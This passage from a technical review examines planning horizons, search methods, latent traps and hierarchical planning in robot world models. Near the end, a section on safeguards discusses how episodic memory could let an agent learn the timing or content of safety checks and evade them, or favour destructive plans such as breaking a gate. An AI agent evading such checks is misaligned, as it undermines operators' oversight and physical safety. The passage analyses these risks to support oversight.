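2. Add 100 random action sequences of the same length.
3. Let the predictor imagine the first $K$ steps of each sequence.
4. Compare these predictions with the image that the expert's camera recorded $L$ steps later.
5. Count how many random sequences get a better score than the expert's.

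The score of an action sequence $a$ is

$$J_L(a) = \min_{1 \le k \le K} \left[1 - \cos\left(\hat{z}_{t+k}(a),\, z_{t+L}\right)\right]$$

where $\hat{z}_{t+k}$ is the latent predicted after $k$ steps and $z_{t+L}$ the latent of the later image. The bracket is the cosine distance, which is zero when two lists of numbers are proportional to each other. Unlike the costs of V-JEPA 2-AC and DINO-WM, this one uses the closest point along the imagined route instead of the last one. (In the wall example, that would change nothing.)

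The expert percentile is the percentage of random sequences that beat the expert. It is 0 for a perfect ranking and about 50 for guesswork. The plannable range is the largest tested $L$ at which the average percentile is 10 or lower. With five imagined steps, the plannable range was 5 to 10 steps, depending on the encoder. The expert needed 16 to 53 steps to finish the tasks, typically about 33.

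The next table shows the percentiles for a predictor built on V-JEPA 2.1, averaged over four tasks with doors and drawers.

| Steps imagined | Target 5 steps ahead | Target 10 steps ahead | Target 20 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.51 | 5.16 | 32.90 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 15.71 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ranking is reliable when the imagined steps reach the target or get fairly close to it. When they fall well short, the ranking can be misleading. In a drawer-closing task with the target 20 steps ahead, about 75% of the random sequences scored better than the expert's when the planner imagined five steps, and none did when it imagined 20.

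The range depends on the threshold. Raising it from 10 to 20 would increase DINOv2's range from 10 to at least 20 steps, and lowering it to 5 would reduce the range of an encoder called VideoPrism from 5 steps to zero. Random actions are also easy to beat. When Alrasheed and colleagues instead used altered copies of the expert's own actions and ran the V-JEPA 2.1 predictor for 30 steps to a target 30 steps ahead, the percentile was 6.5 for moderate alterations and 21.6 for small ones. The plannable range therefore indicates whether a planner can tell good actions from arbitrary ones, but not whether it can find the best ones. It still seems to be informative about real performance, since it correctly predicted success or failure on seven of eight further tasks.

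The team also ran the ranking test on 2,958 recordings of a real robot arm, where the range was between zero and five recorded steps. The released version of V-JEPA 2-AC favoured the recorded actions when the target was one step ahead, but was close to chance at ten. V-JEPA 2-AC was trained on data from a different robot, so it might do better on that one.

### What lengthens the range

Alrasheed and colleagues enlarged the predictor 81-fold, from 3.75 million to 305.5 million parameters. Its predictions improved, but the range stayed at 10 with five imagined steps. Training the predictor on five-step chains of its own predictions instead of single steps raised the range from 5 to 10 for V-JEPA 2.1, but chains of ten or twenty steps did not raise it further. The range exceeded 10 only when the planner used more imagined steps.

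The most telling experiment replaced the learned predictor with the simulator itself, which predicts every outcome exactly, and replaced the latent distance with the true distance of the hand and the objects from where they should be. The target was a point a fixed number of steps ahead on the expert's run, and it moved forward as the robot made progress. Planning five steps at a time, the robot completed 92% of its attempts when the target was five steps ahead and 41% when it was 20 steps ahead. With the learned model, it completed 40% when the target was 20 steps ahead.

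The wall is the remaining explanation for this drop, since there were no prediction errors and latent distances did not fade. A five-step plan cannot reach the target, and the straight-line distance does not show which partial route leads there.

A longer horizon may not be the only remedy, since a cost function that measures remaining work might also have helped, as Singh's step counts did in TwoRoom. But such a cost function may not help much on manipulation tasks. Alrasheed and colleagues trained scoring networks on demonstrations, and these did no better than plain cosine distance when the planner controlled the arm.

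### From ranking actions to finishing tasks

Ranking an expert's actions is easier than choosing every action until the task is complete. The team therefore let the V-JEPA 2.1 planner control the simulated arm on 16 tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Except in the last row of the table, the planner received only a picture of the finished task.

| Steps imagined | New images during the attempt | Target | Success |
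|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | Final picture | 23% |
| 5 | After every step | Final picture | 30% |
| 30 | None | Final picture | 36% |
| 30, same computation as 5 | After every step | Final picture | 47% |
| 30, six times the computation | After every step | Final picture | 52% |
| 5 | After every step | Expert subgoals 5 steps ahead | 76% |

In the first and third rows, the robot sees one image at the start and then plans from its own predictions. Replanning from new images raised success by only 7 percentage points when the planner predicted five steps ahead, but by 16 when it predicted 30. Predicting roughly as far as the goal raised success more than replanning did. This held even though the 30-step planner compared only 17 candidates per round, instead of 100, to keep the computation the same.

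The final pictures came from an expert's run in the same episode, so they showed every object exactly where it should end up. With pictures from another run, in which the objects could be in other places, going from 5 to 30 steps raised success from 25% to 32%, and five of the 16 tasks got worse. This gain is much smaller than with pictures from the same episode, but the test is closer to how people would use such a robot.

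The 76% also depends on subgoals from an expert who had just solved the same episode, which a robot would not normally have. The planner still had to find a way from each subgoal to the next. In a related test with the same kind of subgoals, trained predictors succeeded in 75.8% of attempts, compared with 0.8% for an untrained one.

### The price of a longer horizon

Although longer horizons help, one reason designers keep them short is that longer plans are harder to find. In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) tested CEM on PushT with a DINO-WM model and goals at increasing distances. A plan for this task has two numbers per step, so CEM must choose 100 numbers at a horizon of 50. CEM found a plan that reached the goal in every case at a horizon of 10, in 76% of cases at 30 and in 2.8% at 80. The team counted a plan as successful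 if it reached the goal inside the learned model, so the decline came from the search failing to find such plans, not from errors in the model. In two simpler tasks with walls, CEM still succeeded every time at a horizon of 30, so the decline depends heavily on the task.

The other reason is that errors accumulate over a chain of predictions. Suppose each step adds an error of 1 and also enlarges the existing error by 10%. After $T$ steps the total is $(1.1^T - 1)/0.1$, which is about 6 after five steps and 164 after thirty. Real predictors can do much better. In TwoRoom, the error Singh measured only doubled between 25 and 75 steps.

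For robot arms, the best evidence comes from eight Meta-World tasks with targets 20 steps ahead. When Alrasheed and colleagues extended the horizon from 5 to 20 steps without reducing the number of candidates, success rose from 16.9% to 36.9% with the learned model and from 3.8% to 55.0% with the perfect simulator. The learned model's gain was about 39% of the simulator's. Accumulated error probably explains part of the shortfall, but not necessarily all of it, because the two planners used different scores. At five steps, the learned model even did better than the simulator.

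Errors matter most when the robot gets no new images to correct them. Acting only on imagined steps, the robot closed a door in 85% of attempts with 5 steps and in 35% with 30. Still, the errors seem manageable over moderate distances. On four tasks similar to those in training, a planner with expert subgoals kept its success rate above 90% when it received a new image every 10 steps, but it failed when it received one every 25.

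More candidates do not make up for a short horizon. Alrasheed and colleagues gave the five-step planner ten times as many candidates on three tasks it had always failed, and it still failed all 60 attempts.

### Searching with gradients

With a long horizon, however, a better search method can help. Gradient descent is one alternative to CEM, but over many steps its gradients are unstable because the planner has to compute them through the whole chain of predictions. It also gets stuck in local minima.

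GRASP, the method of Psenka and colleagues, breaks the chain. It starts with a guess at every intermediate latent along the route, usually points on a straight line between start and goal with some noise added. It then adjusts these guesses and the actions together until each guess matches what the model predicts from the one before. The quantity it reduces is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert F(\bar{s}_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \gamma \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert F(\bar{s}_t, a_t) - g \rVert^2$$

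Here $F$ is the world model, $s_t$ the guessed latent at step $t$, $a_t$ the action and $g$ the goal. The first sum penalises jumps that are impossible under $F$. The second pulls every step toward the goal, with a strength set by $\gamma$. Because each term covers a single step, the program can compute all the terms in parallel.

The initial straight line may run through a wall, so the program adds random noise to the guesses in every round to move them off such routes. The bar over $s_t$ means that the program treats this input as fixed when it computes gradients. Otherwise, the optimiser could exploit a weakness of the model. Psenka and colleagues show that a tiny change to some latents far from the goal is enough for the model to predict arrival in one step, without any movement. The program also regularly runs the whole chain from the real starting point and improves the actions with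 a few ordinary gradient steps.

The table gives the share of PushT goals that each method reached, again inside the learned model.

| Horizon | CEM | Gradient descent | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61.4% | 51.0% | 59.0% |
| 50 | 30.2% | 37.6% | 43.4% |
| 60 | 7.2% | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| 70 | 7.8% | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| 80 | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10.4% |

GRASP was also faster, with a median of 8.5 seconds per successful search at a horizon of 40, compared with 35.3 for CEM. But its advantage in success rate is limited to a fairly narrow range of horizons. Up to 40 steps CEM does as well or slightly better, and at 80 GRASP fails to reach nine goals out of ten. GRASP therefore delays the collapse of the search but does not prevent it. The ordinary gradient steps were essential, since success at a horizon of 40 fell to 1.6% without them, while removing the noise lowered it by only about 4 percentage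 points. The test does not show how many of the successful plans would work outside the model.

### Judging proposals instead of optimising them

In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when H-JEPA, a hierarchical planner, runs a long gradient search in AntMaze, a simulated maze for a four-legged robot. At 720 moments they stopped the simulation, carried out the plan from various stages of the search and measured how far the result was from the current subgoal. The first 10 rounds reduced the actual error from 25.3 to 23.0. It was 22.8 after 30 rounds and 23.4 after 90, although the predicted error kept falling throughout. The later rounds mostly found actions for which the model underestimated the error.

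The same model was still useful for comparing plans that did not come from the long gradient search. At each of 300 moments, Liu and colleagues used it to choose among eight candidates, then carried out all eight. When the candidates came from the gradient search, the model picked the best one 12% of the time, no better than chance (12.5%). When they came from a generator trained on recorded runs, it picked the best one 22% of the time, and the chosen actions also ended closer to the subgoal.

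This is because comparing candidates is less sensitive to model error than optimising a plan. If a model underestimates the error of all candidates by the same amount, their order does not change. An optimiser, however, moves towards plans that look better because of the model's error, and ends up where that error is large.

CriticJEPA puts this into practice. For each level of the hierarchy, a generator learns from recordings which actions led from one state to another. During planning, it proposes a set of plans for getting from the current state to the target. The world model predicts the outcome of each plan, and the planner chooses the one that ends closest to the target. A variant first improves each plan with five gradient steps, using a penalty to keep it close to the original. On AntMaze, this variant raised success from 67.6% to 89.1%, averaged over three world models, with 26 times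 less computation than H-JEPA's own search. Without the gradient steps, success was 78.7%.

The world model's contribution varies by task. In AntMaze, following a single proposal without comparing it to others succeeded 44.7% of the time, so the comparison mattered a lot. But in the cube task and a four-room maze, a single proposal solved every episode. The generator had in effect learned a policy for these tasks, and the world model added nothing. PushT remained hard, with success rates of 57.3% for a two-level hierarchy and 22.7% for a three-level one.

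Alrasheed and colleagues obtained a similar result with a vision-language-action policy, which receives a written instruction along with the camera images. They used π0, which they had trained further on Meta-World. At every step the policy proposed eight action sequences, and the V-JEPA 2.1 model chose among them by predicting five steps of each. Success on the 16 tasks rose from 65% to 77%, and no task got worse. On variants of familiar tasks, success rose from 25% to 49%. On tasks with new objects or movements, it rose only from 2.5% to 6.2%, because the model cannot choose a good sequence when all eight proposals are bad.

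The world model also had an advantage over the policy because it compared the outcomes with expert subgoals five steps ahead. The subgoals alone do not explain the gain, because an untrained predictor with the same subgoals did worse than the policy without selection.

In both systems, much of the foresight comes from recorded behaviour and relatively little from search. A proposal can begin with a detour because the recordings contain detours, even if the model predicts only a few steps ahead. An operator therefore cannot judge from the horizon setting alone how far ahead such a robot effectively plans.

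### Larger world models

The largest predictor Alrasheed and colleagues tested has 305.5 million parameters, which is small by current standards. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of 22 million to 8 billion parameters, all with the same frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder, on recordings from 12 types of robot. Prediction errors over nine steps fell steadily as training computation increased.

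All models planned one step ahead in the simple simulated tasks and five steps ahead in the harder ones and on the real robot. The study shows that larger models make better use of the same five steps, but not that scale lengthens the useful horizon, because the horizon did not vary with model size.

In one of the harder tasks, the robot's hand had to move around a kitchen appliance to reach its target. Models with fewer than 300 million parameters left the hand stuck on the wrong side, while larger models increasingly got it past the appliance. In another task, the hand had to come down, push an object across the counter and return to where it started. No model succeeded until its training had used about 10²² arithmetic operations, and only models with at least 2 billion parameters were trained that much.

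Zholus and colleagues at first trained all models on chains of two predictions, and smaller models often beat larger ones in the obstacle task. Larger models clearly did better only after the last phase of training, when the researchers extended the chains to ten steps and at the same time added higher-resolution images.

This need not contradict the finding that an 81-fold larger predictor has no greater range, because the two studies tested different situations. In the ranking test, the target lay beyond the imagined steps, where even perfect predictions are of limited use. In the obstacle task, the target was at most 50 cm away. The paper gives two limits for the length of a step, 10 cm and 30 cm, but even with the smaller one, five steps would cover that distance, so a five-step plan could probably get most of the way round the appliance. Whether the planner recognises the detour then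 depends on the quality of the predictions. The model sizes also hardly overlap, since the larger study's models began to get past the obstacle at about the largest size the smaller study tested.

On a real arm, given only a final picture, the 8-billion-parameter model grasped objects in 67% of attempts and held them up until the end in 50%, compared with 30% and 2% for the smallest model. The success rate for picking up an object and placing it elsewhere improved less, from 17% to 27%, a difference of three successes with 30 attempts per model. Still, V-JEPA 2-AC, with its horizon of 1, had never managed to move a cup this way. RoboJEPA's longer horizon may be part of the reason it succeeded, but it also had a newer encoder, a second camera and about a hundred times as many hours of robot data.

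The obstacle-task result is the most relevant to safety. The small and large models had the same horizon, objective and search, but only the large ones found a way around the obstacle. An operator who relies on a five-step limit to keep a robot from taking detours could therefore lose that protection by installing a better predictor, even if the limit stays the same.

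## Why replanning does not free a stuck planner

A replanning robot looks at the scene again after every few actions. This corrects many mistakes, but the robot can still stay stuck. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) compared planners that carried out one plan to the end with planners that replanned after every planned action. They used JEPA-WM, a close relative of DINO-WM with the same type of encoder but a different predictor. Replanning raised success from 77.1% to 91.0% in PointMaze and from 73.6% to 87.5% in Wall, where the agent must pass through a door. On PushT it made almost no difference (67.4% and 68.1%).

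Replanning can correct a movement that fell short, but not a misleading cost function. The cost depends only on the current state and the goal, so a planner that returns to an earlier state makes much the same choice again, even though that choice has already failed.

### A region that maps into itself

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Latent Traps by Remembering*, give a formal definition of a latent trap. Suppose the search always returns the same plan for the same latent and goal. Planning and acting together then form a fixed map $\Phi_0$ from the latent at one replanning step to the latent at the next, $z_{t+1} = \Phi_0(z_t)$. A latent trap is a region $\mathcal{U}$ of the latent space for which

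$$\Phi_0(\mathcal{U}) \subseteq \mathcal{U}, \qquad z_g \notin \mathcal{U}$$

The first condition means that every step that starts inside the region also ends inside it, and the second means that the goal is outside it. An agent that enters such a region therefore never reaches the goal.

In the grid example, an agent with a short horizon stands still below the wall, so it is trapped in a single square. If it looked one step ahead and had to move every time, it would step sideways, then step back because that move scored best, and alternate between the two squares forever.

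Checking the definition on a real planner would require knowing the map everywhere. Zhao and colleagues therefore count an agent as trapped if, over a set number of simulation steps, its best distance to the goal so far improves by less than 5% of the starting distance. The number of steps ranges from 10 in Cube to 50 in AntMaze. This criterion is looser and also counts agents that would escape later.

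### Standing still and moving without progress

*Stuck in Place* (Lee, Lee and Choi, 2026) tested planners on tasks in which an agent pushes a block into a given position, in 15 settings with different block shapes and image disturbances. In 12 of them, at least 96% of the failures were stalls, meaning the block hardly moved between the 20th and the 30th replanning step. This was also true of familiar shapes and clean images, so unfamiliar conditions were not the main cause.

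The agent's behavior during a stall depended on the search method. One planner used gradient descent with a warm start, meaning that each search began from the unused remainder of the previous plan. In most settings, its agent mostly stayed in place, moving out and back within each group of actions and leaving the scene unchanged. In three settings that Lee and colleagues examined, each group of actions typically differed from the previous one by only 7% to 8%. The world model predicted progress each time, but none occurred.

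With CEM, which samples new plans, the agent kept moving and its plans varied widely. The block still stayed in place in 90% to 99% of the failures in the same three settings, so a robot can be stuck even while it is moving.

### The chance of getting out

CEM's random samples mean that the same scene can lead to different actions, so a trap may leak. Let $q(z)$ be the chance that the next step from latent $z$ leaves the trap, and let $\bar{q}$ be the highest such chance anywhere in it. Zhao and colleagues prove that the probability of still being inside after $n$ steps is at least

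$$(1 - \bar{q})^n$$

The proof multiplies the chances of staying in the trap, each of which is at least $1 - \bar{q}$. It assumes that the plan depends only on the present latent and fresh random numbers, and that the present latent and the chosen action determine the next latent. The chance of escape may vary as the agent moves inside the trap, but it never exceeds $\bar{q}$, however long the agent has been there. A warm start breaks the first assumption because the new plan also depends on the previous one. The result still holds if the previous plan is treated as part of the state.

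The proposition limits how fast an agent can get out and does not guarantee that it ever will. A guarantee requires a minimum chance of escape at every point in the trap. If that chance is exactly 1% everywhere, the probability of having escaped within 100 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Half of all agents have escaped after 69 steps and 99% after 459. V-JEPA 2-AC takes 16 seconds to plan one action, so at its speed 459 steps would take about two hours. If 100 robots are stuck independently in such a trap, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them escapes on the next step. A noisy trap therefore only delays a robot, and an operator who relied on it would need to know the leak rate and how long the robot will run.

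### Searching with more samples

A larger search often frees a stuck planner if the original search was very small. Zhang and Li raised the number of sampled plans per search from 320 to 9,000, and success on PushT with a single plan rose from 12.5% to 67.4%. With larger searches, the benefit of adding samples depends on why the planner fails.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, distinguished two causes of planning failure by computing the planner's own cost for a known solution. If the solution has a lower cost than every plan the search tried, the search missed it. Otherwise, the cost function rated a worse plan at least as highly, and more searching is unlikely to help. On PushT with DINO-WM, the search caused 29 of 34 failures. On short Meta-World tasks, the cost function caused all 67, mainly because of errors in the predicted outcomes. With four times as many samples,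 the search found plans with a lower predicted cost in 108 of 112 Meta-World tasks. But the number of tasks solved fell from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM and rose from 27 to 34 with JEPA-WM, a gain small enough to be chance.

In *EpicWorldModel*, Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026) gave LeWorldModel up to 20 times its usual number of candidates in two large mazes. The table combines these results.

| Test | Plans sampled per search | Success |
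|---|---|---|
| PushT, JEPA-WM (Zhang and Li) | 320 → 9,000 | 12.5% → 67.4% |
| PushT, DINO-WM (Jia and colleagues) | 9,000 → 36,000 | 65% → 73% |
| Meta-World, DINO-WM (Jia and colleagues) | 4,500 → 18,000 | 40% → 38% |
| PointMaze, LeWorldModel (Feng and colleagues) | 9,000 → 45,000 → 180,000 | 64% → 74% → 74% |
| AntMaze, LeWorldModel (Feng and colleagues) | 9,000 → 45,000 → 180,000 | 26% → 26.5% → 25% |

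(The running text of *EpicWorldModel* gives 54% instead of 64% as the starting figure in PointMaze.) Success levelled off in the same way in *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026), which tested a 500-fold range of search budgets. CEM's success rate never rose above 86% in TwoRoom, 76% in Reacher and 68% in Cube. More optimisation can even hurt, although the evidence for this is thin. In *When More Planning Hurts*, Chen (2026) varied the number of improvement rounds at a single decision on PushT. With 4, 8 and 12 rounds, the planner solved 9, 8 and 7 of 16 cases, but both of the lost cases came from the same scene.

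The proposition explains why extra samples help so little in a trap. They change $q$ but not the cost, and they could even lower $q$. If the lowest-cost plan is to stay, a more thorough search finds that plan more reliably and reduces the sampling noise that might otherwise have moved the agent out.

### Remembering errors and remembering places

A planner that keeps a record of the current attempt can avoid repeating itself. Lee and colleagues' program stores the difference between the predicted and real outcomes of an action, then adds it to later predictions for similar actions in similar states. If an action left the block in place, the planner then predicts that it will do so again. On the familiar T-shaped block, this raised success from 53.3% to 68.7%, while starting every search from a random plan instead of the previous one raised it to 66.0%.

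Neither remedy helped much in a medium-sized PointMaze, where the agent had stopped at a genuine minimum of the cost. The model predicted almost perfectly what would happen if the agent stayed where it was, so there was hardly any error to correct. The record of errors changed the success rate by at most 5.3 percentage points, and random starts lowered it from 79.3% to 70.7% under normal conditions.

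Zhao and colleagues change the planner's cost function. Their method, Episodic Kernel Repulsion (EKR), stores the places the agent has visited and penalizes plans that end near them.

1. At each replanning step, the encoder turns the new image into a latent. The program stores this latent if it is far enough from all those already stored, compared with the usual spacing along the agent's path.
2. The search proposes candidate plans, and the world model predicts the latent in which each one ends.
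3. For each predicted latent $\hat{z}$, the program finds the $K$ nearest stored latents $m_1, \dots, m_K$, usually three, and computes a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$\rho(\hat{z}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \hat{z} - m_k \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

4. It adds a penalty to the plan's original cost $C_0$:

$$C = C_0 + \lambda\, \bar{C}_0\, \rho(\hat{z})$$

5. The robot carries out the start of the cheapest plan, and the process repeats.

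Here $\sigma$ sets the reach of the repulsion and $\lambda$ sets its strength. $\bar{C}_0$ is the average original cost of the current candidates, which keeps the penalty in proportion across models. With the default $\lambda$ of 1.5, a plan that ends exactly on the stored latents receives a penalty of 1.5 times this average. The program empties the memory at the start of every attempt.

The grid example shows why the penalty must be large enough. Suppose extra walls turn the ten-step detour into a corridor, so that the agent can only go forward, go back or stay, and suppose it looks one step ahead. Without a memory it never moves, because its own square costs 4 and the next one costs 5. With a memory, every visited square gets a fixed penalty, including the one the agent stands on. If the penalty is 13, the choice is closest after three steps, when going on costs 20 and going back costs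 8 + 13 = 21. The agent goes on and reaches the goal in ten steps. Without memory, this task required a horizon of 9. If the penalty is 10, going back costs only 18, so the agent returns to the start and stays there.

Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the search always proposes a way out whose extra cost is smaller than the extra repulsion on remembered places, every further step inside the trap must end somewhere not yet in the memory. A bounded trap contains a limited number of distinct places, so the agent eventually leaves, although it may visit all of them first. In AntMaze, leaving a trap took a median of 53 simulation steps.

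### Results with and without the memory

The main test covered four tasks and two models, the flat planner LeWorldModel and the hierarchical planner H-JEPA. For each of the eight combinations of task and model, Zhao and colleagues ran the same 150 episodes with and without EKR.

| Task | LeWorldModel | with EKR | H-JEPA | with EKR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 19.3% | 30.0% | 66.0% | 73.3% |
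| FourRoom | 41.3% | 62.7% | 92.7% | 97.3% |
| PushT | 40.0% | 54.7% | 10.0% | 21.3% |
| Cube | 26.7% | 39.3% | 50.0% | 64.0% |

The method needed no training and added about 25 milliseconds to each replanning step, less than 1% of the planning time.

The team had adjusted the settings for each task on the same episodes used to measure success, which inflates these figures. When they froze the settings and ran new episodes, success still rose in all eight cases, for example from 34.7% to 56.7% for LeWorldModel in FourRoom. A single configuration with no adjustment improved success in seven of the eight cases, but only two of those gains were statistically significant.

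That single configuration also worked with DINO-WM, which uses a different encoder and searches with CEM. Success rose from 44.7% to 100% on a long version of PointMaze, with 83 more episodes succeeding, but only from 22.0% to 33.3% on a long version of PushT. As with the repaired cost functions, the largest gains came in navigation.

In seven of the eight main settings, EKR did at least as well as the original planner given four times the samples, while using at most 1.5 times the original computation. The exception was H-JEPA in FourRoom, where success was already above 90%.

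EKR's gain disappeared when its memory stored the imagined end points of earlier plans instead of places the agent had visited. Random changes to the cost, matched in size to EKR's penalty, did significantly worse than EKR in six of the eight settings and often worse than no change. The benefit therefore comes from moving away from visited places rather than from changing the cost in general. But too strong a penalty outweighs the goal. At 32 times the default strength, LeWorldModel's success rate in FourRoom fell to 20.7%.

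### Restarting from inside a trap

These comparisons do not show whether the memory helps agents leave traps or keeps them from entering. To find out, Zhao and colleagues took 160 moments at which LeWorldModel's agent was stuck, 40 from each task. They replayed each episode exactly to a point well inside the trap, then continued it three ways: with the original cost, with EKR and the memories collected so far, and with random changes to the cost. They counted an agent as having escaped if it solved the task or got closer to the goal than before, by more than 5% of the starting distance.

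| Task | Escaped: original cost | EKR | Random changes | Reached the goal: original cost | EKR | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourRoom | 53% | 70% | 50% | 20% | 38% | 5% |
| AntMaze | 54% | 68% | 53% | 3% | 7% | 3% |
| PushT | 70% | 74% | 55% | 33% | 29% | 25% |
| Cube | 23% | 19% | 24% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Across all four tasks, the memory multiplied the rate of escape by 1.45 and the odds of reaching the goal by 2.8. Nearly all of this improvement came from the two mazes. In PushT and Cube, the memory made no clear difference once an agent was stuck, so the gains there in the main test probably came from something else, for example from avoiding some traps in the first place. In Cube, the memory held only about two places when the agent got stuck.

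The first column shows how often agents escape these traps. In FourRoom, agents with the original cost escaped in 53% of cases within at most 90 simulation steps, or about nine replanning steps. If the chance of escape were the same at each replanning step, it would be roughly 8%, far more than the 1% in the calculation above. But most of these agents still did not reach the goal in the time allowed, so escaping one trap often led to only a little progress or to another trap.

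### Traps in hierarchical planners

Setting subgoals reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. In 100 AntMaze episodes that Zhao and colleagues classified, LeWorldModel failed 84 times, 81 of them in traps, while H-JEPA failed 32 times, 21 of them in traps. H-JEPA's traps were also easier to leave. Its agent escaped 86% of them with the original cost, and the memory did not raise that figure.

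The planner from *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* got stuck more often. With two levels, it solved 34.0% of the AntMaze tasks. Using four times as many samples raised this to 35.3%, while using EKR raised it to 56.7%. With three levels, EKR raised success from 28.7% to 44.7%.

Adding a level does not give the planner a memory. In *H-JEPA*, every level encodes only the current image and the goal, and the planner replans from scratch after each short stretch of movement. An agent that returns to the same scene therefore tends to get much the same subgoal as before.

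### Safeguards that rely on repetition

Suppose an operator considers a robot safe near a closed gate because it always bumps into the gate and backs off. This protection depends on the robot repeating the same failed attempt, so adding a memory of failed attempts removes it. The operator might not notice, because the world model, the horizon and the search budget all stay the same.

EKR's penalty pushes the agent away from known places but doesn't direct it toward the goal. Agents with EKR visited more distinct states in all eight settings. Zhao and colleagues found that EKR broadened exploration even in episodes that failed both with and without it. A physical robot using EKR would therefore reach parts of the room it would not otherwise have visited.

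EKR also compares whole scenes rather than positions. After several failed pushes, the penalty rises for plans predicted to leave the gate closed, so plans predicted to change the view rank relatively higher. Those could include breaking the gate, if the world model can predict it. This is an inference from the formula, since Zhao and colleagues tested only simulated tasks in which nothing could break.

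DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, discusses such risks for AI agents in general. An agent that remembers its own successes and failures learns what it can and cannot do, and it might learn the timing or content of safety checks well enough to evade them. EKR is far simpler than the agents DeChant considers, and its memory lasts for a single attempt. But if EKR kept its memory between attempts, restarting the robot would no longer restore the old behaviour.

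DeChant proposes that people should be able to read, add and delete an agent's memories and separate them from the rest of the system, and that the agent should not be able to edit them. EKR comes close to meeting these conditions. Its memory is a separate list that an operator could clear at any time, and saving the camera image with each latent would make the list readable. The program could also use the list to detect when the robot is probably stuck, because new latents keep matching stored ones while the goal remains distant. It could then stop the robot and call a person instead of sending it somewhere new.

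## What subgoals and hierarchical planning change

A planner that stalls on a distant goal can often reach it if someone supplies nearer goals along the way. V-JEPA 2-AC moved a cup to a new place in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%, but only because Assran and colleagues gave it two intermediate goal pictures, one showing the object in the gripper and the other showing it close to its destination. The system planned toward the first picture for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the final goal for the last 4, switching on schedule whether or not the arm had reached the current goal. Assran and colleagues say that doing without the intermediate pictures would require planning over a long horizon.

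The person who took the pictures had in effect done the long-range planning by deciding that the gripper must go to the cup first. A hierarchical planner does that planning itself. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed such planners, whose higher levels predict in less detail. He also co-authored the papers on two systems that implement the idea, HWM and H-JEPA.

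### Two levels with one encoder

HWM is the two-level planner from *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*. On the robot, its fine level has the same design as V-JEPA 2-AC, and both levels learned from the same roughly 130 hours of recordings.

1. The program cuts out a segment lasting between a third of a second and four seconds, and picks a frame at each end and a random one in between.
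2. An action encoder compresses all the ordinary actions between two of these frames into a macro-action of four numbers.
3. From the latent of one frame and the macro-action, the coarse model predicts the latent of the next frame, skipping everything in between.

The action encoder and the coarse model train together to reduce the error of this prediction, so nobody has to specify which macro-actions are useful.

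During planning, both levels use V-JEPA 2-AC's distance formula. The coarse level measures the distance to the goal image, and the fine level measures the distance to the latent predicted after the first macro-action.

In the cup example, a misplaced gripper adds 6 to the goal distance and a misplaced cup adds 4. Suppose the coarse level considers a plan with two macro-actions, first moving the gripper to the cup and then carrying the cup back. The goal distance is 10 after the first macro-action and 0 after the second. The formula scores only the last prediction, so the coarse level accepts the detour. The resulting subgoal is to have the gripper around the cup, and the fine level's distance to it starts at 6 and falls with every step.

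On the robot, both levels of HWM look only two of their own steps ahead. The flat planner in the same study looked six ordinary steps ahead and still never moved a cup. It requires 216,000 single-step predictions per decision (2,400 candidates × 15 rounds × 6 steps), while HWM's two searches together require 98,000. HWM's advantage therefore comes from the length of its coarse steps, not from the amount of search.

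Long steps also make distant predictions more accurate. To predict two seconds ahead, the fine model chains up to 16 predictions, while the coarse model makes one. The fine model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the coarse model beyond about one and a half.

Macro-actions have no natural limits, unlike the movements of an arm, so the search could choose four numbers that correspond to no real movement. To prevent this, the program stores the last 4,096 macro-actions from training and clips each of the four numbers to the range between its 2nd and 98th percentiles. This keeps the coarse model within the conditions it learned from, and the coarse plan roughly within the range of movements that people made in the recordings. But clipping doesn't limit the effects of those movements, and an ordinary sweep of the arm can still knock over a glass.

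### What the robot could do with one picture

The team tested the flat planner and HWM on ten layouts with a cup, the same ten with a box, and seven drawer tasks, with five attempts at each. In a further test, they also gave the planner a picture of the gripper at the object, which it worked toward before the final goal. The table includes Octo, an open-source robot policy that accepts goal pictures.

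| Planner | Pictures supplied | Cup | Box | Drawers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Final goal | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| HWM | Final goal | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Flat | Grasp, then final goal | 80% | 80% | – |
| HWM | Grasp, then final goal | 80% | 80% | – |
| Octo | Grasp, then final goal | 20% | 10% | – |

The flat planner's success rate rose from 0% to 80% when it was given subgoal images. The world model was the same in both tests, so its predictions were good enough for each half of the task. Without subgoals, nothing led the planner to begin with the first half. Alrasheed and colleagues' expert subgoals had a similar effect in simulation. The images alone do not explain the flat planner's success, since Octo had them too and mostly failed.

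The test does not show that the fine model could have predicted the whole task at once. To find the detour by itself, a flat planner would need accurate predictions all the way to the cup and back, and the fine model's predictions get worse the further ahead it predicts. Planning was at fault in the sense that better targets fixed the problem, but a longer search with the same model might not have fixed it.

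HWM, which finds its own subgoals, succeeds less often than planning with the hand-made picture, by 10 percentage points for the cup and 20 for the box. According to *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, most of HWM's failures were near misses or errors in judging depth, probably because a coarse subgoal lacks the detail that a precise grasp needs.

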